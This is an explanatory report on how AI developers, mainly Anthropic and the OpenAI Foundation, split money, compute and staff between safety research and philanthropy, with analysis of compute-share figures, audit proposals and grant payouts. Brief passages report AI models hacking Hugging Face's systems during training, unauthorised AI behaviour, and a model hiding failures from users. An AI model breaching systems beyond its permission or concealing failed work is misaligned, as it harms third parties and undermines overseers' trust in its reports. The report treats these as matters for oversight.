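# How AI developers should divide resources between safety research and philanthropy

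## What AI developers have to allocate, and the choices they face

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI and Anthropic, control money, shares, computing power and skilled labour that they need not put into their products. They can use these resources to make their own systems safer, or give them away to medical research, the very poor, or workers who lose their jobs to AI. The debate over how to divide them is young and rather scattered, partly because developers had far less to divide until recently.

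In November 2026, Anthropic priced its first public sale of shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company itself sold about 956 million of the shares, raising roughly $79.4 billion in cash. Suppose the directors decide they can spare $1 billion of it. They could hire safety researchers to look for ways the next model might deceive its users or help someone make a weapon, or they could give the researchers they already have more chips for experiments. They could also endow a charitable fund and let its managers choose the causes, or buy insecticide-treated bed nets, a cheap and well-studied way to keep children from dying of malaria. Money spent on one of these options can't be spent on the others. Bed nets help people alive today but do nothing about AI. Safety research might prevent a disaster or find nothing, and either way it may improve a product the company sells.

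The money available to AI developers grew quickly. OpenAI reorganised its ownership in the autumn of 2025, giving the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation access to much more money. In March 2026 the Foundation's chair, Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, some of it towards an earlier promise of $25 billion. Anthropic began selling access to Claude only in early 2023. According to A News, in *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about thirteen times as much as a year before, and was valued at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported a back-of-the-envelope estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the valuations of leading American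 AI firms could add $37 billion or more a year to philanthropy.

The warnings grew too. Anthropic has said that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and The Straits Times, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, counted roughly 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of its prospectus. (Any prospectus lists ordinary business risks as well, so the page count is weak evidence of alarm.)

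### What a developer can spend

Such a company may not have a surplus. Anthropic lost $104 billion in those nine months. Most of that, $94.3 billion, reflected changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly notes that their holders can convert into shares and that gained value as the company did. Without those changes, the loss was nearly $10 billion. A News also reported that the company had committed to pay about $895.4 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, which is close to the total the company raised from its share sale.

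So "surplus" here means a developer's discretionary resources, since it cannot mean leftover profit. These resources are the money, equity, computing power and staff time that the developer may use as it chooses after meeting its legal and contractual obligations.

Cash is the simplest of these resources, and the one on which suppliers, lenders, employees and tax authorities have first claim. The developer can spend what remains on anything in the example above, though assembling a safety team takes longer than arranging a shipment of bed nets.

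Equity means shares in the company. A developer can commit shares without spending any cash. If it issues new ones, existing shareholders bear the cost because they then own a smaller part of the business. The value of a pledge of equity can also change quickly. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion on Thursday 19 November 2026. By the following Tuesday, its shares had fallen below the offer price and the company was worth just over $1 trillion, as Dagens PS reported in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. A 5% stake would have lost nearly half its value in five days. A charity also can't use shares to fund its work until somebody sells them or the company pays a dividend.

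Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which companies measure in chip-hours or as a share of their total. Contracts may commit a developer to paying for chips and data centres years ahead, but the developer can largely choose what to run on them, apart from the capacity it owes to customers. It can move a thousand chips from training its next model to safety experiments without raising more money, though this slows the training run. Developers can also give compute away. OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* advertises a job securing model access and tokens (the units of text by which companies meter the use of a model) and exploring buying or renting compute, as part of a plan to supply grantees.

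Staff time is the hardest resource to reallocate. The people who can run safety experiments on a frontier model could often be building the next one instead, and they can resign if they dislike what their employer asks of them. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the talent behind its models "will need to be directed, even more so than it has already" towards checking that the models are safe, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He gave no figure for this shift.

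### Who decides

"The developer" is shorthand for at least three sets of people with separate powers.

The company's directors and managers decide how to use its cash, compute, staff and the shares it sets aside. They also control the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, despite its name, because Anthropic chose to make it a limited liability company that it owns outright. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would commit 5% of its shares to the fund if stockholders approved. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, pointed out that such a company does not have to give anything away and that Anthropic could take the money back, as Marketplace reported in *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026).

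A foundation that owns part of a developer is separate from the developer and has its own charitable mission and board. The OpenAI Foundation is the leading example. It controls OpenAI, according to Boston 25 News in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, yet it has advertised for someone to manage its relationship with the company and obtain access to models. That suggests the Foundation can give money more easily than it can redirect OpenAI's computing power.

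Founders and employees also give away their own wealth. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will donate 80% of their equity, which KSL valued at $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them, Dagens PS noted. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A matching programme combines personal and corporate giving. Employees pledge equity and Anthropic adds some of its own, and about half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

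Anthropic adds all this up to roughly 20% of its shares for public purposes, but that total combines three kinds of decision. At the offer price, the founders' pledge alone comes to about 8% of the company, more than the 5% meant for the fund, and the board has no say over it. Anyone advising "Anthropic" to put safety before bed nets therefore needs to specify whose decision they mean, since Amodei can assign researchers and chips to safety work as chief executive but can also buy bed nets as a private shareholder.

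Both companies are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit businesses whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose, according to its *Public Benefit Report*, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for the long-term benefit of humanity. The duty to balance lets directors forgo some profit for such a purpose, but it does not specify how much. A board could also read Anthropic's purpose as a reason to fund safety research, medicine, or both.

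Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the larger a company's side effects on outsiders, the less ordinary corporate governance can serve those outsiders, and that AI's side effects may be larger than any before. It therefore set up a trust with independent trustees. They serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointing new trustees, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, said in an Associated Press report, republished by Boston 25 News as *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*, that without tax reform and a less permissive attitude to billionaires' power, nothing guarantees that even public benefit corporations will act in the public interest.

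### What counts as safety research, and what as philanthropy

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and dangerous-capability testing (measuring whether a model could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen). Internal safety research is safety research that a developer's own staff do on the developer's own models. Capability research aims to make AI systems more able or more efficient. Philanthropy means giving money, equity or services for public purposes without expecting payment, and it includes humanitarian aid. AI resilience work helps society withstand harm from AI without changing the AI itself, for example through better defences against engineered disease.

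A single payment often fits two of these categories. A grant to a university laboratory that studies how models deceive people funds safety research, but it is also philanthropy because the donor receives no payment in return. The OpenAI Foundation budgets for this kind of work under a third heading, resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, lists its four areas: biological defences, cyber-defences, the effects of AI on young people, and "AI model safety", which is safety research by any ordinary definition. He gives the programme this wider scope because alignment, which OpenAI's early team thought was the main problem, now looks to him like "only one part of the puzzle".

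He may well be right about the puzzle, but the wide label makes the accounts hard to read. The $25 billion promise covers both curing diseases and resilience, and resilience includes both model safety and children's wellbeing. Nobody can tell from it how much will go to making AI systems safer. Sorting by purpose is better for anyone who wants to know what the money achieves. The form of a payment still matters because it affects independence. An employee may find it harder than a university group to publish a result that embarrasses the developer.

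Discounts for charities raise a different difficulty, because they benefit the public but also bring the company paying customers. About 25,000 nonprofits, most with fewer than ten staff, use Anthropic's discounted plan, and the head of a Texas food bank said the savings from using Claude let it feed more people, according to the same Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. A charity that has rebuilt its scheduling around Claude will probably keep paying for it. The value of the gift also depends on how it is calculated, since a discount may look large at list price while the chips behind it cost the company much less.

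Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026) announced an initial $150 million to pay 1,000 people to work at American nonprofits for a year. This is closer to a plain gift, although the program will also teach all of them to use Anthropic's product.

Disease research that a company does with its own model is even harder to classify. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that Claude designed new protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target in the body. This is an early step in drug design that usually takes a specialist weeks or months for each target. She also writes that the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to produce its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, instead of up to a day. The Ebola work is help in an emergency, while the protein work could lead to medicines and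 also advertises Claude to drug companies. The OpenAI Foundation plans to work on Alzheimer's disease with outside research institutions. Two developers may therefore pursue much the same goal while one records the cost as company research and the other as charity, so ranking developers by how much they "give" would be misleading.

Anthropic separates its activities by whether they also earn money. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) keeps biomedical research, nonprofit discounts and safety research inside the company because all three have some for-profit value, and reserves the new fund for the rest. This is a sensible way to organise a business, but it is also an admission that safety research partly pays for itself, since a model that reliably does what its user intends is both safer and easier to sell. That matters for any claim that a developer makes a sacrifice by funding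 safety research.

### Four positions

On the safety-first view, a developer should make its own systems safe before it gives anything away, because its staff know those systems best and a serious failure could harm everyone. Amodei leans toward this view, saying that the hardest safety work lies ahead, although his company is also setting up a charitable fund.

Some people want the money to go first to charities with measured results, because people are dying now of causes that money can prevent. The philosopher Peter Singer called the new AI fortunes a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to act on extreme poverty. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy urged Anthropic's fund to support existing, effective nonprofits, and warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who mistook business skill for philanthropic wisdom.

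A third group would divide the resources, arguing that AI brings benefits to spread as well as dangers to contain. The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as "built to address both".

The last position is that developers should not make the choice, because the wealth is the public's or because a few rich people should not set society's priorities. DeVaan holds that the wealth of such companies "belongs to the public in the first place". Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, recommended that Anthropic give its shares directly to the public. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns to ordinary people. But direct gifts to so many people leave each with little. Musk's own plan to give every American child one SpaceX share would give each child about $150, at a total cost that the law professor Ray Madoff estimates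 at roughly $10 billion.

Amodei was talking about his staff, Singer about donors' private fortunes, and DeVaan about the wealth of whole companies. A developer could in principle satisfy Amodei by allocating researchers and chips, while its founders satisfied Singer by donating their shares.

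## How much computing power and money goes to safety research

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work. It published the estimate in September 2026 in a post titled *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Anthropic tracks compute partly because outsiders could check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Compute is easier to verify than researchers' attention because buying and running chips produces purchase contracts and electricity bills.

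### What the 6% measures

The percentage is the compute Anthropic used for safety work that week divided by all the compute it used for AI R&D. Safety work includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae. Neither figure includes the compute customers use when they talk to Claude.

Some research helps both safety and capability. Anthropic counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work and called its figures conservative for that reason, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Work that leaned towards safety presumably counted as safety, even if it also made the model better. The figures are therefore conservative in how they treat evenly balanced work, but otherwise they depend on somebody's judgement of which way a project leans.

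Infobae also reported Anthropic's caveat that safety research often needs less compute than training a very large model. A team that studies the inner workings of a small model may need only a few chips, while a frontier training run can occupy tens of thousands. Anthropic could therefore devote 6% of its compute to safety and a much larger share of its researchers. The caveat is fair, but it doesn't show whether 6% is enough. Anthropic could report the same percentage whether its safety teams had all the chips they could use or were waiting for more. The length of the queue for chips would be more informative than the percentage.

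One week is also a short sample. A large training run that began on 13 July would have lowered the share, and a round of pre-release testing would have raised it. Anthropic itself chose the week and classified the work. It plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access to internal data, and monitor figures like this one.

Reports disagree about what a second figure from the same post, 12%, measures. Soni, Infobae and Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* took it to mean that safety work used 12% of the compute for R&D that AI led or carried out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that between 6 and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported that AI-driven work, whatever its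 purpose, used 12% of R&D compute.

The first reading is probably right. Three outlets share it, and it fits Ghaffary's phrase "depending on the type of research." The word "monitoring" doesn't fit it, since monitoring means watching what models do in use rather than studying them. EconoTimes published its version five weeks after Soni, and no other outlet shares its reading.

If the first reading is right, AI-led projects used at most about half of Anthropic's R&D compute, because 12% of half is already the full 6% that went to safety. If they used a quarter, they would account for half of all safety compute, and safety's share of the remaining R&D compute would be 4%. Anthropic separately claims that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, but that figure refers to work, not compute, so it doesn't show how much compute AI-led projects used. The higher safety share in AI-led work doesn't necessarily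 mean that the agents favour safety. The largest training runs may fall outside the AI-led category, which would make safety projects a bigger part of the compute within it.

### From a percentage to dollars

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million went to free access to Claude. This left at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

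Six per cent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million for the half-year, or roughly $14 million a week. At that rate, the spare $1 billion from the earlier Anthropic example would pay for about 17 months of safety compute.

The estimate could be far off. It applies one week's share to six months, and the $5.93 billion includes staff use of Claude for work unrelated to research. The estimate also leaves out salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of research that needs few chips.

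The $356 million is 6% of the research bill, 4% of the whole compute bill and about 2% of the company's revenue for the period, so a press officer and a critic could each quote an accurate percentage and leave very different impressions. Ghaffary's wording, taken literally, applies 12% to the whole compute bill, which would give more than $1 billion, three times as much.

The bill may also understate what safety research costs Anthropic. The company says in the prospectus that customers want more compute than it has, so it might otherwise have earned money from the chips it uses for safety experiments. Tom's Hardware reported that all of Anthropic's work draws on one pool of chips. The company hasn't explained how it divides that pool.

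### Comparing Anthropic with other developers

Judging whether 6% is high or low for the industry would require figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI that use the same definitions. According to Wheatley, Anthropic published its methods so that other developers could take the same measurements. OpenAI once pledged to safety work 20% of the compute it had secured at the time, and some scientists have called for a third of R&D budgets to go to safety. These figures are a pledge and a proposal rather than measurements, and the first is a share of compute while the second is a share of spending.

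Even if each developer published the percentage of its compute that goes to safety research, outsiders still wouldn't know the amounts. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, has only tentative estimates of how much compute each of the best-resourced developers uses. Compute is harder to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams, because each belongs to a company that runs AI chips for many other purposes. Independent safety indices are of limited help because they grade companies on their policies and conduct, and a company can write a good policy without spending much on research.

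In September 2026, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and it disclosed six such reports, Soni wrote. The reports give outsiders some idea of what goes wrong, but they do not show how much the company spends on preventing it.

Ghaffary reports that OpenAI also paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A pause like this can cost the developer a lot of money for the sake of safety, but it doesn't increase the amount of safety research unless the developer gives the idle chips to its safety teams. Even without that, the pause would raise safety's share of research compute, because the total would shrink.

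### A scheme for checking the numbers

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that developers slow AI progress by moving compute from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Most of the proposal concerns record-keeping that would let companies prove they had done this, using figures that competitors and the public could trust.

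The company would begin by logging every job that runs on its chips, with the number of chip-hours and the type of chip. For a research job, the log would also include the owner's name, the code and data, and links to any agents that the job started or that started it. Agents start jobs of their own, so an auditor who finds a suspicious experiment needs these links to trace it back to a person. For a customer's request, the log would include the model, the amount of text and whether the exchange is later used for training.

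Next, the company would convert all its chip use to a common unit, such as one hour on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose a safety team uses 1,000 hours on H100s while a capability team uses 1,000 hours on newer chips that are three times as powerful. The safety team has half of the two teams' total raw hours, but only a quarter of the converted hours. Without the conversion, a company that gave its old chips to its safety teams could overstate their share of its computing power.

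AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also improves safety. This includes training better models, generating data for them and running experiments on new algorithms. The company would separately list chips that are switched off, broken or waiting as spares.

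In Dean and Larsen's example of a possible result, capability R&D takes 64% of all compute, non-capability R&D 4%, serving customers 19%, classifiers that watch for misuse 4%, and idle chips 7%. The remaining 2% is customer traffic that the company later trains on, which brings the capability total to 66%. Non-capability work makes up about 6% of R&D compute (4 out of 68). That happens to match Anthropic's figure, although the definitions differ.

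The company would publish this breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion rates, an estimate of its errors and short descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects. It would pick the projects at random, giving those that use more compute a higher chance of selection so that big projects are hard to hide. In 30 independent draws, a mislabelled project that used a tenth of the non-capability compute would have about a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and one that used a hundredth would have about a 26% chance.

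Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, and move to financial filings or dedicated regulation as soon as possible. The penalties would give chief executives and boards a reason to check the numbers before signing the disclosure.

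Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives could lie, or that employees could deceive the executives. The figures could also become less accurate without anyone lying, because people adjust their work to suit a measure once something depends on it. A team might run experiments on computers that the company doesn't count, or describe a capability project as safety research, which may also be good publicity. They argue that the basic method would not be reliable under this kind of pressure during a real slowdown, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%.

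An error of that size is tolerable for the paper's purpose but bad for measuring safety research. In the paper's example of a slowdown, capability work falls from 66% of all compute to 20%, so an auditor could be off by six percentage points and still see the change. But non-capability R&D starts at 4%. If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, the error could be larger than non-capability R&D's entire share.

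The slowdown example also shows how shares can mislead. Non-capability R&D nearly triples, from 4% of all compute to 11%, but its share of R&D compute rises from about 6% to 37%, mostly because capability R&D shrinks. Most of the compute taken from capability work goes to customers.

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail and published quickly because they consider the matter urgent. The proposal's accounting method still looks useful, even to someone who doesn't want a slowdown, since any promise about safety compute needs an agreed way to count it.

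### A project that could count either way

The safety share is most open to dispute at the sorting step. For example, a team might train a model to admit when it has failed at a task instead of claiming success. This is safety research, because a model that hides small failures may hide large ones. It is also product development, because customers will pay more for a coding assistant whose reports they can trust, and the company will probably use the same training data in its next model.

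The earlier example split has 68 units of R&D compute, 4 of which are already counted as non-capability work. For simplicity, we can treat all 4 as safety research. The honesty project uses another 2 units.

| How the company counts the project | Safety compute | Safety share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| As capability work, because it has some capability benefit | 4 units | 5.9% |
| Half as safety, half as capability | 5 units | 7.4% |
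| As safety work, because safety is its main benefit | 6 units | 8.8% |

The reported safety share rises by half from the top row to the bottom row, even though the amount of research is the same. The capability share falls only slightly, from 94% to 91%.

Dean and Larsen's rule puts the project in the top row. Under Anthropic's rule, it counts as capability work if staff judge the benefits to safety and capabilities equal, but presumably as safety work if they think safety benefits slightly more. One reviewer's change of mind could move the share by almost three points. Anthropic's 6% would therefore probably be lower under Dean and Larsen's stricter rule, but how much lower depends on how many such projects the company has.

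Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, defend the strict approach. They want a definition that slows AI progress when companies obey it, still works when companies relabel projects to evade it, and is clear enough for reasonable experts to apply consistently. Counting everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three conditions, but they reject that option, partly because it would leave companies no exempt compute for improving safety. In doubtful cases, though, they would rather count harmless work as capability work than exempt real capability work.

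For slowing AI down, this seems right, since a loophole would attract whatever the rule was meant to stop.

The strict approach undercounts safety effort because it leaves out research that makes a model both safer and more useful, which may be some of the most valuable safety work a developer does. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. That makes sense for a limit on compute, but Anthropic says safety research often needs little compute.

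The non-capability total can also overstate how much goes to safety research. Westover and Sheffield would exempt some narrow product development from the capability count, so the total could include work such as a new billing tool, which does not make a company's models any safer. The company would need to list safety research separately for readers to know how much it receives.

### Why compute, staff and dollars give different rankings

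Even if every developer sorted its projects in the same way, the ranking would depend on the unit of measurement. In a hypothetical example, Developer A is large and its safety teams mostly study small models, while Developer B is smaller and its safety teams run expensive tests on its biggest models. Each researcher costs $1 million a year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $6 billion | $2 billion |
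| Safety compute | $240 million (4%) | $200 million (10%) |
| Research staff | 2,000 | 800 |
| Safety staff | 300 (15%) | 80 (10%) |
| Total safety spending | $540 million | $280 million |
| Safety share of R&D spending | 6.75% | 10% |

Company A has more safety staff and spends more on safety in total, while Company B devotes a larger share of its compute and spending to safety. Either could truthfully advertise itself as the more committed of the two.

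The right unit depends on the question. Total dollars are the best guide to how much research the world gets, although a company that pays more for the same chips or staff will seem to do more. The share of a company's spending that goes to safety is a better guide to its priorities. Compute shares can change within days, so a figure for a single week may overstate or understate a developer's usual share. Staff numbers change slowly and are harder to inflate for a week, but they don't measure whether researchers have adequate access to chips.

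Staff numbers are also becoming a poorer guide to research effort as AI does more of the work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Soni reported that in August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. That is nearly six agents per employee, and a count of safety staff would not include any of the agents.

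## What AI developers and their foundations give away

Grants are easier to count than safety research because each one has a recipient and an amount, but developers often announce gifts long before anyone receives the money. The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion and, by December 2026, had apparently paid out several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's founders have promised shares worth several times $25 billion, and most of those shares have probably not reached a charity yet.

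### What the OpenAI Foundation owns

Until recently, the nonprofit behind OpenAI gave away very little. It began as a research laboratory in 2015 and scaled back its own work after setting up a for-profit business in 2019. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it made $7.6 million in grants.

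The OpenAI Foundation's wealth dates from October 2025, when OpenAI completed its reorganisation and left the Foundation with 26% of the company. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued that stake at around $130 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's holdings at the end of December 2025 at about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who monitor whether OpenAI keeps the promises it made when it reorganised, estimated that the stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

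All three values are estimates, because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange and nobody knows what price a large block would sell for. The company reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. If the two valuations used the same method, the equity alone gained about $10 billion between October and December 2025, ten times what the Foundation later said it would spend in a year.

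The Foundation's stake could also shrink. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the American government 5% of their equity. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for not saying whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly the Foundation's. If all of OpenAI's 5% came from the Foundation's 26%, the Foundation would lose nearly a fifth of its holding, and the company's other investors would lose nothing.

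### Promised, approved and paid

The Foundation set no deadline when it promised the $25 billion in October 2025. Part of the $1 billion or more that it planned in March 2026 counts towards that sum, so adding the two would count that part twice. Taylor wrote that the Foundation expects to "invest" the money, a looser word than "grant", though most press reports treated the two words as the same.

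| | Amount | Share of the $167 billion held at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised, with no deadline | $25 billion | 15% |
| Planned for the year from March 2026 | at least $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Approved in the eight months to December 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| Paid out of those approvals | several hundred million dollars | less than 0.6% |
| Granted in 2025 | about $41 million | 0.02% |

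The figures for approved and paid grants are the least certain. They come from TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, a short item on a Chinese technology news site that relayed another outlet's report. The item appears to attribute both figures to the Foundation's latest tax filing, but that filing covers 2025 and the Foundation approved these grants in 2026, so the figures may have come from the Foundation itself. They are consistent with its plan, set in March, to spend $1 billion within a year. If they are right, the Foundation had approved that much by December, which puts it ahead of schedule on approvals but behind on payments.

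A gap between approval and payment is normal, because funders often pay for a multi-year research project in instalments and stop if the project fails. But payments are a better guide than approvals to how much good the money has done so far.

The payout rate depends on the valuation used. A billion dollars is about 0.8% of Observer's $130 billion valuation of the stake, 0.6% of the year-end total and 0.5% of the September estimate. At a billion dollars a year, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years, even if every dollar counted towards that total.

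### Whether the law sets a minimum

American private foundations must distribute about 5% of their assets each year. For a foundation with $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion.

The rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation, despite its name. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity, a category with no such minimum. Most public charities rely on many donors, who can stop giving if a charity hoards their money. But OpenAI's nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, so its donors have almost no leverage over how fast it spends.

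The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI before they allowed the reorganisation. The main ones, which Not For Private Gain has gone through point by point, cover matters such as who appoints directors and who may halt the release of a model, but none sets a minimum payout.

Not For Private Gain argues that the pace is too slow, and surprisingly so given what OpenAI's leaders believe about the future. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has said he expects that by the end of 2026 it will have an internal system he would call artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person across most kinds of work). Someone who believes that should want to spend money now on preparing for such systems.

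A reasonable defence of the Foundation's lower payout is that such a new team would waste some of the money if it had to give away 5% a year. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and going from $41 million in one year to $1 billion in the next is already a 24-fold increase. Jacob Trefethen, who runs its life sciences programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in grants at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker. With a 5% payout, the whole Foundation would have to give away about 16 times that sum every year, and would probably have to sell billions of dollars of unlisted shares to do it.

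So one year at 0.6% is weak evidence of hoarding. Several more years at that rate would be harder to excuse, particularly if the stake kept growing by more than the Foundation gave away. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* describes a coalition of more than 60 organisations that formed partly out of concern about whether OpenAI's charitable assets would keep serving the public.

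### Where the Foundation's grants go

The Foundation's main announcements for 2026 that give an amount come to about $515 million.

| Programme | Announced in 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | at least $225 million | Alzheimer's research and public scientific data |
| AI resilience | at least $130 million | Biological and cyber-defences, model safety, young people |
| Civil society | $100 million | Using AI to get proven medical treatments to patients |
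| Community nonprofits | $59.5 million | Local services, health, arts and journalism |

That is about half of the $1 billion the Foundation has reportedly approved. The rest may include grants from its jobs programme and resilience grants that it approved after Zaremba gave the $130 million figure. When he wrote, the Foundation was still finalising even the grants included in that figure.

Life sciences is the largest programme in the table. In April, it gave its first $100 million, for work on Alzheimer's and similar diseases. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that any researcher can use. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that AI can analyse biological data well but still needs more observations of the world, and that no single company or laboratory has enough reason to pay for data that everyone else can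 use for free.

One of the grants goes to OpenADMET, which will measure how small molecules move through the body and then run open competitions to predict the results. About 90% of the drugs that developers test in patients fail, often because they do not reach the right tissue or stay there long enough, so developers want better predictions. Another project, CTD Commons, will try to acquire the regulatory files of abandoned drugs. These files contain animal tests, manufacturing details and letters from the regulator, little of which researchers publish. A company that could read them might avoid repeating a failed experiment.

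The case for these grants seems strong, since a drug company would not willingly pay to help its rivals. The weak point is the delay, because a dataset finished in 2028 might contribute to a drug that reaches patients in the late 2030s, if it contributes to one at all.

The hepatitis C grant should work much faster. A pill-based cure has existed for over a decade, yet about two-thirds of Americans with the disease have not been treated. The Foundation is giving $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, a group of American health organisations, which aims to double cure rates, starting in four states. Makanju writes in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that AI tools could search medical records for patients who have dropped out of care, so that overstretched staff know whom to call. Like spending on bed nets, the grant goes towards delivering an existing remedy rather than discovering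 a new one, but the patients live in a rich country, where each cure probably costs far more than a net.

The community grants are small and numerous. In December 2025, the Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 of the nearly 3,000 organisations that applied. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a further $9.5 million, mostly for health groups such as Dollar For, which helps low-income patients get hospital bills forgiven. In October 2026, the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 organisations, an average of about $307,000 each. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists recipients including a legal aid office serving Kern County, California, and a jazz workshop in Nashville that wants to make its concert archive searchable.

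These community grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI or none. That makes them closer to ordinary charity than Anthropic's discounts on Claude are. But the fund chooses organisations partly for their interest in AI, so a food bank that mainly needed a new freezer would have a harder time getting a grant. Nearly everything else the Foundation funds also involves AI.

Some of the Foundation's money may replace spending that OpenAI would have done anyway. In June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that will help American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appear to have contributed from company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid its own share, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and gave RAISE US nothing extra, so it lacked what philanthropists call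 additionality. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, and the contribution is a small part of a billion dollars. But the temptation to spend the Foundation's money in place of the company's will recur whenever a project serves both the Foundation's mission and OpenAI's interests.

Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's product serves humanity matters as much as where the money goes, which is what tax forms show. He is right that grants are only part of OpenAI's effect on people, good or bad, but they are the part outsiders can add up.

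### Anthropic's fund and its growth rule

Anthropic has promised its Public Benefit Fund 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. That stake would have been worth about $100 billion on the company's first day of trading and a little over $50 billion five days later. Even the lower figure is about twice the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has promised, but the two are hard to compare. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion is an amount to spend, whereas the 5% is an endowment that Anthropic would own and need not spend at any particular rate.

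The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Business Today stresses that these additions are discretionary. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not disclosed the baseline, how it would measure each rise, or whether it would cap the stake.

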